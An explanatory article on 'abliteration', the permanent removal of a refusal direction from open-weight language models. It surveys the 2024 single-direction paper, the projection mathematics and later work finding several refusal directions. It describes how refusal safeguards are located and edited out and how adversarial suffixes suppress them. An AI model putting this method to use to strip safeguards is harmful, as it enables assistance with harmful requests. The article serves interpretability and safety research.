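# Abliteration: removing refusal from open-weight language models, and what survives inside them

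## Open-weight models, refusal and directions in activation space

Abliteration is a permanent edit to a language model that stops it from refusing requests. Whoever makes the edit finds the direction in the model's activations that separates, on average, requests it refuses from requests it answers, then changes the model's parameters so that it can no longer use that direction.

The word "abliteration" comes from failspy, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, by another user, mlabonne. It seems to blend "obliterate" and "ablation", a term machine-learning researchers borrowed from surgery for removing part of a system to see how the rest works without it.

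Removing one direction from a model might stop it from refusing harmful requests without stopping it from recognizing them. It might also weaken both abilities and unintentionally damage others, such as factual accuracy. News reports tend to present the result as a model with its guardrails gone. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes the edit as cancelling the patterns that a model learns in order to identify harmful requests, which does not separate recognition from refusal.

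### Open weights

A language model consists mostly of numbers, including billions of parameters, or "weights", that are adjusted during training. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Some developers keep the weights private and offer the model only through a web page or a programming interface. As the US telecommunications agency NTIA explains, users can then submit inputs and receive outputs but have no direct access to the weights. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it.

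Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot fix their copies, monitor what they ask or cut off their access. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can do all three: it can quickly repair the model for every user by replacing the file, log requests and close accounts. After an open-weight release, it can publish a corrected version, but the old one still runs, even offline, and deleting the model from a hosting site does not remove the copies people already have. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats open-weight releases as irreversible, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) states that released models "cannot be recalled". Copies also cross borders, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats their misuse as a problem that countries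 share.

The same openness makes the research possible. To find out what an edit did to a model, researchers have to compare its weights and activations before and after the edit, which outsiders cannot do through a web page.

### How a model learns to refuse

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text and adjusts its weights until it predicts well what comes next. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues text. Given a question about picking locks, it may produce an answer or more questions like it, since lists of questions also occur on the web.

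Further training turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, which follows instructions but refuses some of them. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with the answers they want. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they collect people's judgements of the model's answers and adjust its weights towards the answers people preferred. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) names both as ways of teaching refusal. Some of the requests are harmful, and the developer wants the model to refuse those. When Abu Shairah and colleagues put different kinds of unethical request to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, it replied with nearly the same stock phrases each time. They suspect that this sameness is part of what makes refusal easy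 to locate inside a model.

An instruction-tuned model refuses by the same process that produces its other text. It computes a probability for every possible next word, and the most likely words are "I cannot". Filters that block harmful inputs or outputs are separate pieces of software. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with other components and may include such a filter. A person who downloads open weights gets the model and can choose whether to run a filter beside it, but the refusals are part of the weights. Removing them permanently requires changing numbers that the model also uses for grammar and knowledge of chemistry, so an edit aimed at refusal could in principle disturb almost anything else the model does.

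Refusal training also leaves most of a model's underlying ability intact. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, observed that the fine-tuning techniques of the time had largely failed to remove capabilities from models. This is why an edited model can give substantive answers once it stops refusing.

### Activations, layers and the running total

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a mid-sized model. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Every layer computes two contributions. Its attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and its other component, a small network known as an MLP, works on each token's list by itself. The layer adds both to what was there before. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models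 Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the paper that traced refusal to one direction, describe the step in symbols that amount to this:

list after the layer = list before the layer + attention contribution + MLP contribution

The MLP runs after the attention output has been added to the running total, and its own output is then added too. Researchers call this total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

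An activation is the list of numbers at one point in this process, such as after a particular layer and at a particular token. Because layers add to the total rather than overwrite it, an early layer's contribution stays readable further on unless a later layer cancels it.

### Concepts as directions

An activation of two numbers would be a point on a sheet of paper, and one of three numbers would be a point in a room. A direction is a line through that space. Real activations have far more dimensions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each activation as a point that lies some distance along each of thousands of directions, many of which the model has learned to treat as features of its input. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*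 (2026) expresses this idea by writing the activation as the sum of the vectors of all the concepts present, where each concept has its own vector, or list of numbers.

Suppose activations had only three numbers, and a researcher found that the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) tracks whether a text is in French. To read the concept from an activation, she multiplies it by the direction entry by entry and adds the products. A French sentence with the activation (5, 5, 2) gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 + 0 × 2 = 7. An English sentence with the activation (3, −1, 2) gives 1.8 − 0.8 + 0 = 1. If other sentences follow the same pattern, she can classify any sentence that scores above 4 as French. The third number, which might track a topic the two sentences share, doesn't affect the score.

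Suppose a second direction, (0, 1, 0), tracks how formal the text is. Multiplying this list with the French direction's as before gives 0.8, rather than the 0 that directions at right angles would give. Moving an activation one unit along the French direction therefore also raises its formality reading by 0.8. In the same way, abliteration can cause off-target effects, which are changes in something other than refusal.

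Geometry alone does not settle how large the side effects of abliteration should be. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) points out that even randomly chosen directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, which suggests that the side effects should be small. But the concepts one would worry about, such as harm or danger, are hardly random with respect to refusal.

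Researchers usually find a direction by comparing representations. In the standard example, which *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats, subtracting the representation of "women" from that of "men" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". This shared difference is a candidate for the gender direction. Researchers look for a refusal direction in the same way, but they compare requests instead of words.

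It is less clear how far the hypothesis holds in general. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, an older set of word representations, solved 75% of the analogies in one test by this kind of arithmetic, but fewer than 30% in a larger one. Some concepts have a different shape, such as the days of the week, which several language models arrange in a circle. Researchers looked for a linear representation of other concepts, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive, and did not find one. Lee and colleagues do list positive findings for refusal, but they argue that a claim about a direction is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place inside it, the concept and the data. A refusal direction therefore belongs to one model and depends on the requests used to find it. A single direction may not capture all of a model's refusals.

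### Probing, steering and removing

Researchers test claims about directions in different ways, and the results do not license the same conclusions.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a property can be read from a model's activations. The French example is a simple case. Lee and colleagues recount a more instructive one, in which a small model learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes for white and black pieces were only 62 to 75% accurate, but probes for "my" pieces and "your" pieces reached 99%. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers tested for the wrong property. Even when a probe succeeds, it shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

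Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs, to see how its behaviour changes. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they amplified it, the model's answers drifted towards the bridge. This shows that a direction can change behaviour, but not whether the model produces the same behaviour in the same way without steering, since a strong enough push may have effects that never occur in ordinary use.

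Removal uses projection to take a direction's contribution out of the activations. If a behaviour then disappears, it depended on that direction. Arditi and colleagues found that adding the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. A behaviour that persists after removal is harder to interpret, because it may never have depended on the direction, or the model may have a second way of producing it.

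If a probe can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones by an edited model's activations, then the information survived the edit. This does not show that the model uses the information when it composes an answer. Testing that would require steering along the direction the probe found, or removing that direction, and seeing whether the answers change.

### KL divergence

Probes and interventions look at one property at a time. For a single figure that covers a model's output as a whole, researchers use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one model's next-word probabilities differ from another's. Write P(x) for the probability that the original model gives to a word x, and Q(x) for the probability that the edited model gives to it. Then

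D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible next words. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly, and it grows as they part.

Suppose the original model starts a reply with "Sure" with a probability of 80% and "Here" with a probability of 20%. If the edited model's probabilities are 70% and 30%, the KL divergence is about 0.026. If they are 20% and 80%, it is about 0.83. Swapping the two models in the calculation changes the first figure to about 0.028, so two papers that report a KL divergence may not have computed quite the same thing.

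Researchers usually average the figure over many harmless prompts, on which an edited model should behave like the original. A low average is good evidence that everyday behaviour has hardly changed, but it can hide a large change on a few prompts. If the two models match exactly on ninety-nine prompts and the hundredth gives 0.83, the average is about 0.008, less than a third of the figure for the mild shift from 80% to 70%. The measure also compares only outputs, so it can miss differences in activations between two models that give almost the same probabilities for the next word.

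## The 2024 experiment that traced refusal to one direction

Abliteration grew out of a project with a different aim, to find out how chat models produce refusals. Arditi and colleagues worked on it in the winter of 2023–24 as part of ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a research training programme. They began by looking for a "refusal circuit", the particular attention heads and neurons that together make a model refuse. In a preview from April 2024, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they reported finding the rough outlines of a circuit but learning little from it. They then studied the concepts that the model's activations represent instead of its individual parts.

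The team's new hypothesis was that many kinds of harmful requests produce the same intermediate feature in a model's activations, and that this feature causes the model to refuse. If so, removing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless ones. Both predictions held in all 13 instruction-tuned models the team tested. The paper appeared in 2024 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

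Much of the method was older. The preview credits earlier researchers with finding directions that separate harmful from harmless requests. One group had added such a direction to the model Vicuna 13B, which raised its refusals of harmless requests by 8 percentage points. Another had steered a model's multiple-choice answers away from refusal, but the same steering did not get past refusals in free text. Arditi and colleagues got past refusals in free text by removing a direction altogether. One of the paper's supervisors later commented under the preview that people often wrongly credit the paper with inventing steering. In the same comment, the supervisor counted about 5,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, three of which had more than 100,000 downloads.

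### A difference of averages

To find the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran a model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, recording its activations at the same point each time. They averaged the activations within each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Dividing the difference by its length gives a unit vector, which I'll write as r in the formulas below.

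Averaging works because the requests within a set differ in topic, wording and length, and these differences mostly cancel over many requests. Subtracting one average from the other then leaves the systematic differences between the two sets. One is refusal, since the model refuses nearly everything in one set and answers nearly everything in the other. Another is harmfulness, and perhaps a third is more menacing vocabulary. The subtraction cannot separate these differences from one another.

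The calculation gives a different candidate direction at each point in the model, so the team tried the candidates on further requests and chose one, partly on whether it passed both the removal and addition tests. They then measured its effects on fresh requests, so the reported effects are not flukes of the selection. But because they selected partly for passing both tests, the experiment shows only that each model has at least one direction that does, not how many other candidates would have passed.

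### Removing the direction

Write h for an activation and h·r for its reading along the refusal direction, which is worked out as in the French example. Projection subtracts exactly that much of r:

h' = h − (h·r) r

Suppose activations had only three numbers, and the averages were (5, 3, 6) for harmful requests and (3, −1, 2) for harmless ones. Dividing the difference, (2, 4, 4), by its length, 6, gives r = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). A harmful request with the activation (4, 1, 6) has a reading along r of 4/3 + 2/3 + 12/3 = 6. Subtracting 6r, which is (2, 4, 4), leaves (2, −3, 2), whose reading along r is 2/3 − 6/3 + 4/3 = 0.

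The projection changed all three numbers but removed only the activation's component along r. For example, the direction u = (2/3, 1/3, −2/3) is at right angles to r, since u·r = 0. The reading along u was 8/3 + 1/3 − 12/3 = −1 before the projection and is 4/3 − 3/3 − 4/3 = −1 afterwards. The projection leaves the reading unchanged along every direction at right angles to r.

A harmless request might have had the activation (2, −3, 2) from the start. Projection would leave it unchanged, and every later part of the model would then receive the same input for both requests. With thousands of numbers instead of three, this would happen only if the requests' activations had differed only along r. Any differences between harmful and harmless requests along other directions remain after projection.

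Most concepts will be neither parallel to r nor exactly at right angles to it. Let u now be the unit vector of any concept, and let c = u·r, the cosine of the angle between the two. Projection turns u into u − cr, and the squared length of what remains is

1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c²

A concept with a cosine of 0.1 to the refusal direction keeps 99% of its squared length after ablation. At 0.5 it keeps 75%, and at 0.8 it keeps 36%. Only a concept that lies exactly along the refusal direction disappears completely. What remains may be less useful to the model than these figures suggest, because the model's later layers were trained on the signal at its original strength. Researchers can train a new probe to detect the weakened signal.

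The side effects should be largest on requests whose activations strongly express the refusal direction, because the reading along u falls by c(h·r). In the example, where h·r was 6, a concept with a cosine of 0.5 would lose 3 units of its reading. On a request about cooking, where h·r is near zero, it would lose almost nothing. An edit could therefore disturb related concepts on harmful requests while barely changing the results of tests made up of ordinary questions.

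Arditi and colleagues performed the subtraction throughout the model while it ran, and showed that an equivalent change to the weights makes the effect permanent.

### Refusals with and without the direction

The 13 models ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters and came from five families: Qwen from Alibaba, Yi from 01.AI, Gemma from Google, and Llama-2 and Llama-3 from Meta. The team tested removing the direction with 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark whose categories include fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations.

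The researchers scored the replies in two ways. The refusal score is the share of replies that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a separate model trained to spot harmful content, classifies as safe. Removing the direction lowered Llama-3 8B's refusal score from 95% to 1% and its safety score from 97% to 15%.

The gap between 1% and 15% means that at least 14 of the 100 replies contained no stock refusal but still counted as safe. Some may have been vague or irrelevant, and others may have refused in unusual words. Phrase matching can also count a reply as a refusal when the model apologizes and then answers. Arditi and colleagues discuss such problems. Neither score measures how often the edited model gave a competent answer to a harmful request.

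HarmBench, another benchmark, comes closer, because its attack success rate is the share of replies that a classifier judges to have done what the request asked. The rate rose from 7.0% in the original Qwen 7B to 79.2% in the edited version, but only from 0.0% to 22.6% for Llama-2 7B. A reply can fail without being a refusal, so these figures can't be read as refusal rates.

Llama-2's low figure depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. The default prompt tells Llama-2 to avoid harmful content. Without it, the edited model's success rate was 79.9%, about the same as Qwen's. A plausible explanation is that the edit removed Llama-2's trained habit of refusing but left its ability to follow a written instruction not to help.

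The team also ran the opposite test, adding the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. In the preview's examples, Gemma 7B refused to list five books on machine learning on the grounds that the field can serve malicious purposes. When asked why gamification matters in education, it responded that gamification is harmful and potentially addictive.

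Gemma's refusals cited harm, which is consistent with two explanations. The direction might represent something like "this request is harmful", which leads the model to refuse. Or it might trigger refusal directly, in which case the model would probably still cite harm, because refusals in its training data usually do.

### What happened to other abilities

Arditi and colleagues compared the original and edited models on standard tests, because a model that had lost its general competence would also stop refusing properly. The tests included MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC (school science questions), and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems).

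Nearly all the scores stayed within the 99% confidence interval of the original model's score. The exceptions included some results for Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, fell consistently across models.

This is more reassuring for large tests than for small ones. If a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, the 99% interval around its score extends about 3.7 percentage points either way, so a real loss of two points could easily go unnoticed. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which narrows the margin to about one point and makes it possible to rule out much smaller losses.

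The results rule out the possibility that the edit stops refusals by breaking the model. They are weaker evidence that it leaves everything else unchanged, because the questions are mostly harmless and, by the formula above, side effects should be smallest on harmless questions. Exam questions with short answers are also a poor test of whether a model stays coherent over a long reply. Arditi and colleagues say that coherence is hard to measure and that each of their metrics has flaws.

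### "Necessary and sufficient"

The experiment showed that removing the direction stops refusal and adding it causes refusal. Calling the direction "necessary and sufficient" for refusal would suggest more than the experiment established.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on the internal workings of models, calls a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Arditi and colleagues' removal test fits the definition of necessity fairly well. Their addition test showed that adding the direction was enough to cause refusal, but it doesn't meet the definition of sufficiency because the rest of the model was running normally, including the later layers that turn the direction into the words of a refusal.

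Both results also hold only for the conditions tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that removing a feature might destroy a behaviour on one set of inputs, while another feature compensates on a different set. Llama-2 may be an example, since the same edit had very different effects with and without the system prompt. As with any steering, the model may not use the direction this way when nobody intervenes.

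Arditi and colleagues have some evidence against that last possibility. Certain strings of apparent nonsense, known as adversarial suffixes, make a model answer a harmful request when a user adds them to the end. The team found that such a suffix suppresses the refusal direction inside the model, so refusal varied with the direction even in an unedited model. They ran this test on only one model and one suffix.

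Biologists have had a similar argument about their own experiments. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary*, object that biologists, especially neuroscientists, have borrowed the phrase carelessly from formal logic. In logic, if A is necessary and sufficient for B, neither ever occurs without the other. Removing and stimulating a group of cells can't show that. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that they would prefer "indispensable and inducing". Those words also fit the refusal direction better, at least for the models and requests tested in the 2024 experiment.

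Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use refusal as their worked example of the same problem in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). They argue that an experiment that changes activations supports the claim that intervening at that point changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will carry over to new kinds of jailbreak. They also cite Arditi and colleagues among papers that describe mere correlations in causal language. That seems unfair, because the main results in Arditi and colleagues' paper come from interventions. The more general warning does apply to that paper, since a direction that reliably steers a model may mix several concepts and may not be the only direction that works.

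### Three conclusions that do not follow

The direction may not represent refusal alone. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* shows how removing a part can mislead researchers about what the part does. The paper describes removing transistors one at a time from a simulated chip that ran old video games, and checking whether each game still started. Removing some of the transistors stopped only Donkey Kong. It would be wrong to call these "Donkey Kong transistors", because they carry out simple operations such as addition, and that game happened to depend on them in a way the others did not.

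Arditi and colleagues also found direct evidence that the refusal direction has another role. In base models, which had not yet gone through refusal training, the direction already separated harmful from harmless requests. This suggests that refusal training connected an existing distinction, perhaps a representation of harm, to a new behaviour. According to the preview, "refusal direction" is a name of convenience, and the direction might represent "harm", "danger" or something with no interpretation at all.

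The experiment also doesn't show that refusal has only one component. The method would return one direction even if there were several, because the difference between two averages is always a single vector. Suppose a model used one direction to refuse requests about fraud and another to refuse requests about violence, with an angle of 60° between them. If the harmful set contained both kinds equally, r would lie midway, 30° from each. Removing r would then leave each direction with half its length, since sin 30° is 0.5. If the model needed more than half the usual signal to refuse, both kinds of refusal would stop, and the experiment would give the same result as if there were only one direction. Later researchers did find several. *Minionese* (2026) describes these findings in its summary of the field, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports several directions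 from its own comparison of 11 sets of refusals.

The experiment also can't rule out that the model uses the direction for something besides refusal. The team removed it everywhere the model might have used it, for any purpose. If the model also relied on it to judge how dangerous a chemical is or how serious a medical symptom sounds, it lost that input too. A standard test would detect this only if its questions depended on such judgements, and the drop in TruthfulQA scores shows that the removal affected answers to at least one kind of question.

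Arditi and colleagues describe the paper as evidence that a refusal direction exists, rather than as a study of the best way to find it, and they say that their method relies on rules of thumb. They also caution that the result may not hold for models they did not test, especially larger models, proprietary models and models trained by other methods. In the preview, they acknowledged that they did not know how a model computes the direction from the text of a harmful request, or how it gets from the direction to the words of a refusal.

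## Experiments that found more than one component of refusal

The 2024 experiment left open whether refusal has more than one component. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for further directions that control refusals of harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares refusals given for different reasons, including refusals of harmless requests that are unclear or impossible. Both papers report more than one direction, but they differ on whether the directions belong to separate mechanisms.

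### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues set two conditions for a refusal direction. Adding more of it must make the model steadily more likely to refuse, and projecting it out must make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. They ran an automated search for directions that met both conditions, instead of subtracting averages. They studied seven chat models of 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

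They also searched for whole families of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone starts from a few directions at right angles to one another, b₁ to bₙ, and contains every mixture of them in which no weight is negative:

direction = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where every λ is zero or more and at least one is above zero

Two starting directions span a quarter of a plane, and three span a region shaped like the corner of a room. If b₁ is (1, 0, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1, 0), the cone contains (0.8, 0.6, 0) but not (0.8, −0.6, 0), because giving b₂ a negative weight would reduce refusal while b₁ increased it. The cone counts as a refusal cone only if every direction in it can control refusal.

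A cone contains infinitely many directions, so the researchers drew 256 at random from each cone and projected them out one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. That figure is somewhat generous, because more of the sampled directions had little effect as the number of dimensions grew. In Gemma 2 2B, the results became much worse beyond four dimensions. They worsened less in larger Qwen models, perhaps because those models' activations are longer lists of numbers (5,120 in the 14B model, 1,536 in the 1.5B one), with more room for distinct directions.

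### Why directions at right angles can interact

In these cones, projecting out b₁ leaves the reading along b₂ unchanged, so it is unclear why b₂ doesn't keep the model refusing. The model might need a stronger signal than b₂ provides alone, or the reading along b₂ might change later in the network.

Wollschläger and colleagues took the ordinary refusal direction, the difference of averages, and found another refusal direction exactly at right angles to it. They then removed each in turn and tracked the other through the layers on 128 harmful instructions. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

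For example, suppose an activation has a component of 6 along v and 1 along r, and the two directions are at right angles. If the component along v exceeds 2, a later layer adds the excess along r. Here it adds 4, so the component along r rises to 5. If a researcher projects out v before that layer, the layer adds nothing and the component along r stays at 1. The projection doesn't change the component along r directly, but it prevents the later increase.

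The researchers therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions u and v meet it if, at every layer under study,

cos(x, u) = cos(x₋ᵥ, u) and cos(x, v) = cos(x₋ᵤ, v)

Here x is the activation in a normal run, and x₋ᵥ is the activation at the same layer when the researchers remove v throughout the model. In words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears in the activations.

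They found several refusal directions that approximately met this condition with the ordinary refusal direction and with one another. Removing any of them made models comply with harmful requests more often than removing a random direction did. But removing the first of these directions had a success rate of only about 36%, compared with 53 to 80% across the seven models for the ordinary direction. Each further direction tended to have a smaller effect than the one before. Either the search became harder as the conditions accumulated, or the models have only a few such directions.

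The researchers removed several of the independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B to check that they were distinct, and this had more effect than removing one. They also trained an adversarial suffix that suppressed the first independent direction, so text in a prompt can affect that direction. But because they trained the suffix for this purpose, the test doesn't show that the direction matters for ordinary requests.

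Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal, which is more than their test shows. Two directions could have no effect on each other's readings and still feed the same later component, which then produces the refusal. The researchers also acknowledge that they optimized all their directions towards the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

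### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline many requests that have nothing to do with harm. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, a team at the Qatar Computing Research Institute assembled 11 sets of requests from four public benchmarks. Six sets concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four contain requests that lack necessary information, have no definite answer, require an ability the model doesn't have, or treat the model as a person. The last set comes from a benchmark for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

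The team computed a difference of averages for each set. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between the resulting directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53° to 66°. Hate speech and crime had almost the same direction (cosine 0.92), while the directions for incomplete requests and over-refusal were nearly at right angles (−0.06). The safety and policy directions formed one cluster, and the directions for unclear or impossible requests formed another.

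Sampling noise does not explain these differences, because when the team recomputed a direction from other requests of the same kind, the average cosine between the two was above 0.95. Topic alone does not explain them either, since every set covered many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all 11. The team also rewrote the requests in a set to keep the topic but prompt a different kind of refusal, then steered Gemma with the new direction. One rewriting raised the number of refusals citing the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three others shifted only four to seven replies towards the intended reason, and two had no such effect. The directions probably track the reason for refusing, but the rewriting test only partly supports this.

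### The same trade-off, in different words

Although the 11 directions point different ways, they had similar effects when the team added them to the models' activations. With strong steering, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones, whichever direction the team used. The team compares this to a single control knob that, when turned up, makes a model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

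Some of this similarity is a ceiling effect, because all directions look alike once a model refuses nearly everything. At a moderate strength, the direction for unqualified advice made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful requests and 82% of harmless ones, while the direction from incomplete requests made it refuse 92% and 38%. The general trade-off was the same, but the refusal rates for harmless requests were quite different.

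Steering along these directions also changed how the models refused. When a user asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for incomplete requests replied that it couldn't understand the question. Steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal. That second direction made Gemma cite its limitations in all 25 replies in one test, while Llama still refused most often on safety grounds.

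Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured this change in wording more directly. They added the direction for harmful content while Gemma 2 9B answered ten requests for its system prompt or similar information, all of which it already declined. The model still declined more than 80% of the time, but words and phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16.

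### A shared core

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses sparse autoencoders to explain why such different directions have similar effects. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of items from a large dictionary. Each item, called a feature, has its own direction. The network is called sparse because it learns to use only a few features at a time. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

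The autoencoders for Gemma had 16,384 features. For each of the 11 kinds of refusal, the team ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on harmless requests the model answered, and kept the top 1,000. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, and the team calls these a shared core. Other features were specific to a few kinds of refusal, such as one for requests to transcribe audio and another for anonymous threats.

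Directions built from the same features can still point different ways. Suppose a model has two features, A and B, at right angles, and refuses whenever their readings add up to more than 3. Requests about crime have readings of (6, 2), unanswerable requests have (2, 6), and harmless ones have (0, 0). The difference of averages gives a crime direction proportional to (3, 1) and an unanswerable direction proportional to (1, 3). Their cosine is

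(3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.6

Adding 3 units of either direction to a harmless request raises the total by 3 × 4/√10, or about 3.8, and the model refuses. The two directions are 53° apart but have exactly the same effect on whether it refuses. The proportions of A and B could still affect the model's wording.

The core may be smaller than the overlap suggests. Khindkar and Povarova report that in one of these Gemma autoencoders, only about 91 features are active at a time, so a list of 1,000 might include many that barely distinguish refused requests from answered ones. Ten of the 11 kinds were also compared against the same pool of harmless requests, which would make their lists more alike. The steering results are better evidence. Adding the average direction of only ten top-ranked features increased refusals in much the same way as the original directions, while randomly chosen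 features had much weaker effects.

### What remains after removal

Removing a direction separates the kinds of refusal more clearly than adding one, because it can end all refusals of one kind and only some of another. In the example, projecting out the crime direction changes a crime request's readings from (6, 2) to (0, 0), so the model answers every such request. An unanswerable request goes from (2, 6) to (−1.6, 4.8), and its total of 3.2 is still enough for the model to refuse. A weaker unanswerable request, with readings of (1.5, 4.5), would end up with a total of 2.4 and get an answer.

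The team found a similar pattern when it removed a single safety direction from three models. The table gives the percentage of requests that the models still refused, out of 47 of each kind.

| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Hate speech | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Unqualified advice | 6 | 4 | 2 |
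| General safety | 11 | 15 | 2 |
| Other safety concerns | 15 | 43 | 17 |
| Over-refusal benchmark | 4 | 30 | 6 |
| Incomplete | 34 | 11 | 15 |
| No determinate answer | 45 | 49 | 28 |
| Unsupported ability | 45 | 38 | 28 |
| Treats the model as a person | 45 | 40 | 47 |

The original Gemma had refused all these requests, so its column shows a fall from 100%. The team reused the same requests for Llama and Qwen, whose original versions may have answered some of them.

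Gemma's refusals of requests that treat it as a person fell by more than half, which the angles between directions alone would not predict. The direction for these requests had a cosine of 0.23 with the direction for general safety. If the removed direction resembled the general safety one, removing it should have left the direction for these requests with about 95% of its squared length. The large fall suggests that these refusals also depended on something they shared with safety refusals.

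The effect of removing a direction depends heavily on the requests used to find it. In another test, the team removed a direction derived from any one of the 11 sets, and at most about 14% of Gemma's refusals in a mixed pool turned into answers. So a direction that readily causes refusals when added may do little when removed. In the paper's main table, removing a direction drawn from all 11 sets turned 70 to 87% of refusals into answers, depending on the model. But the appendix gives averages of only 35 to 46% for directions of that kind, which is weaker support for a large shared component.

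Khindkar and Povarova found a sharper separation when they switched off autoencoder features instead of removing a whole direction. Switching off features tied to harmful content reduced Gemma's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, but Gemma still refused every request about itself. Switching off features tied to requests about the model reduced refusals of those requests to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Most of the fall to 35% came from Gemma giving evasive replies instead of formal refusals, so it disclosed little more than before. Each test used only 10 to 20 requests.

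### One direction or many?

The single-direction result is about controlling refusal, and it can hold even if a model represents refusal in several ways. In the example with A and B, one direction can make the model refuse anything, although two features contribute to the decision. Both papers are compatible with this, and both reject the idea that the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests captures everything in the model that is relevant to refusal.

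The studies differ on how separate the components are. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for different ways to control one kind of refusal and concluded that there are independent mechanisms. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers several kinds of refusal and describes them as mixtures of largely shared features. Both descriptions could be true of the same model. In the example, A doesn't depend on B, so the two could be representationally independent, but they still add to the same total. The forum post *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* presents a similar finding more cautiously. It reports two refusal directions at right angles, tied to two categories of harm, but notes that distinct geometry doesn't prove distinct causes.

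The number of components may also vary between models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that refusal in OLMo-3, an open-weight model from Ai2, depended mainly on one narrow signal. Removing a single direction reduced the model's refusals in one test from 25% to zero. Refusal in Llama 3.1 8B appeared to draw on a broader set of representations, though the evidence was less thorough.

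The two accounts suggest different reasons why an edited model still refuses some requests. If independent mechanisms are responsible, some harmful requests, potentially on any topic, should still trigger refusals because another refusal direction remains strong on them. If the kinds of refusal are different mixtures of shared features, most of the remaining refusals should concern unclear or impossible requests, and the model should explain them by its own limitations or a lack of information. Gemma's results fit the mixture account better. Llama still refused 43% of the requests in one safety set, which may be because of an independent mechanism or because the removed direction matched those requests poorly. To tell which, researchers would have to measure the other refusal directions on the requests that an edited model still refuses.

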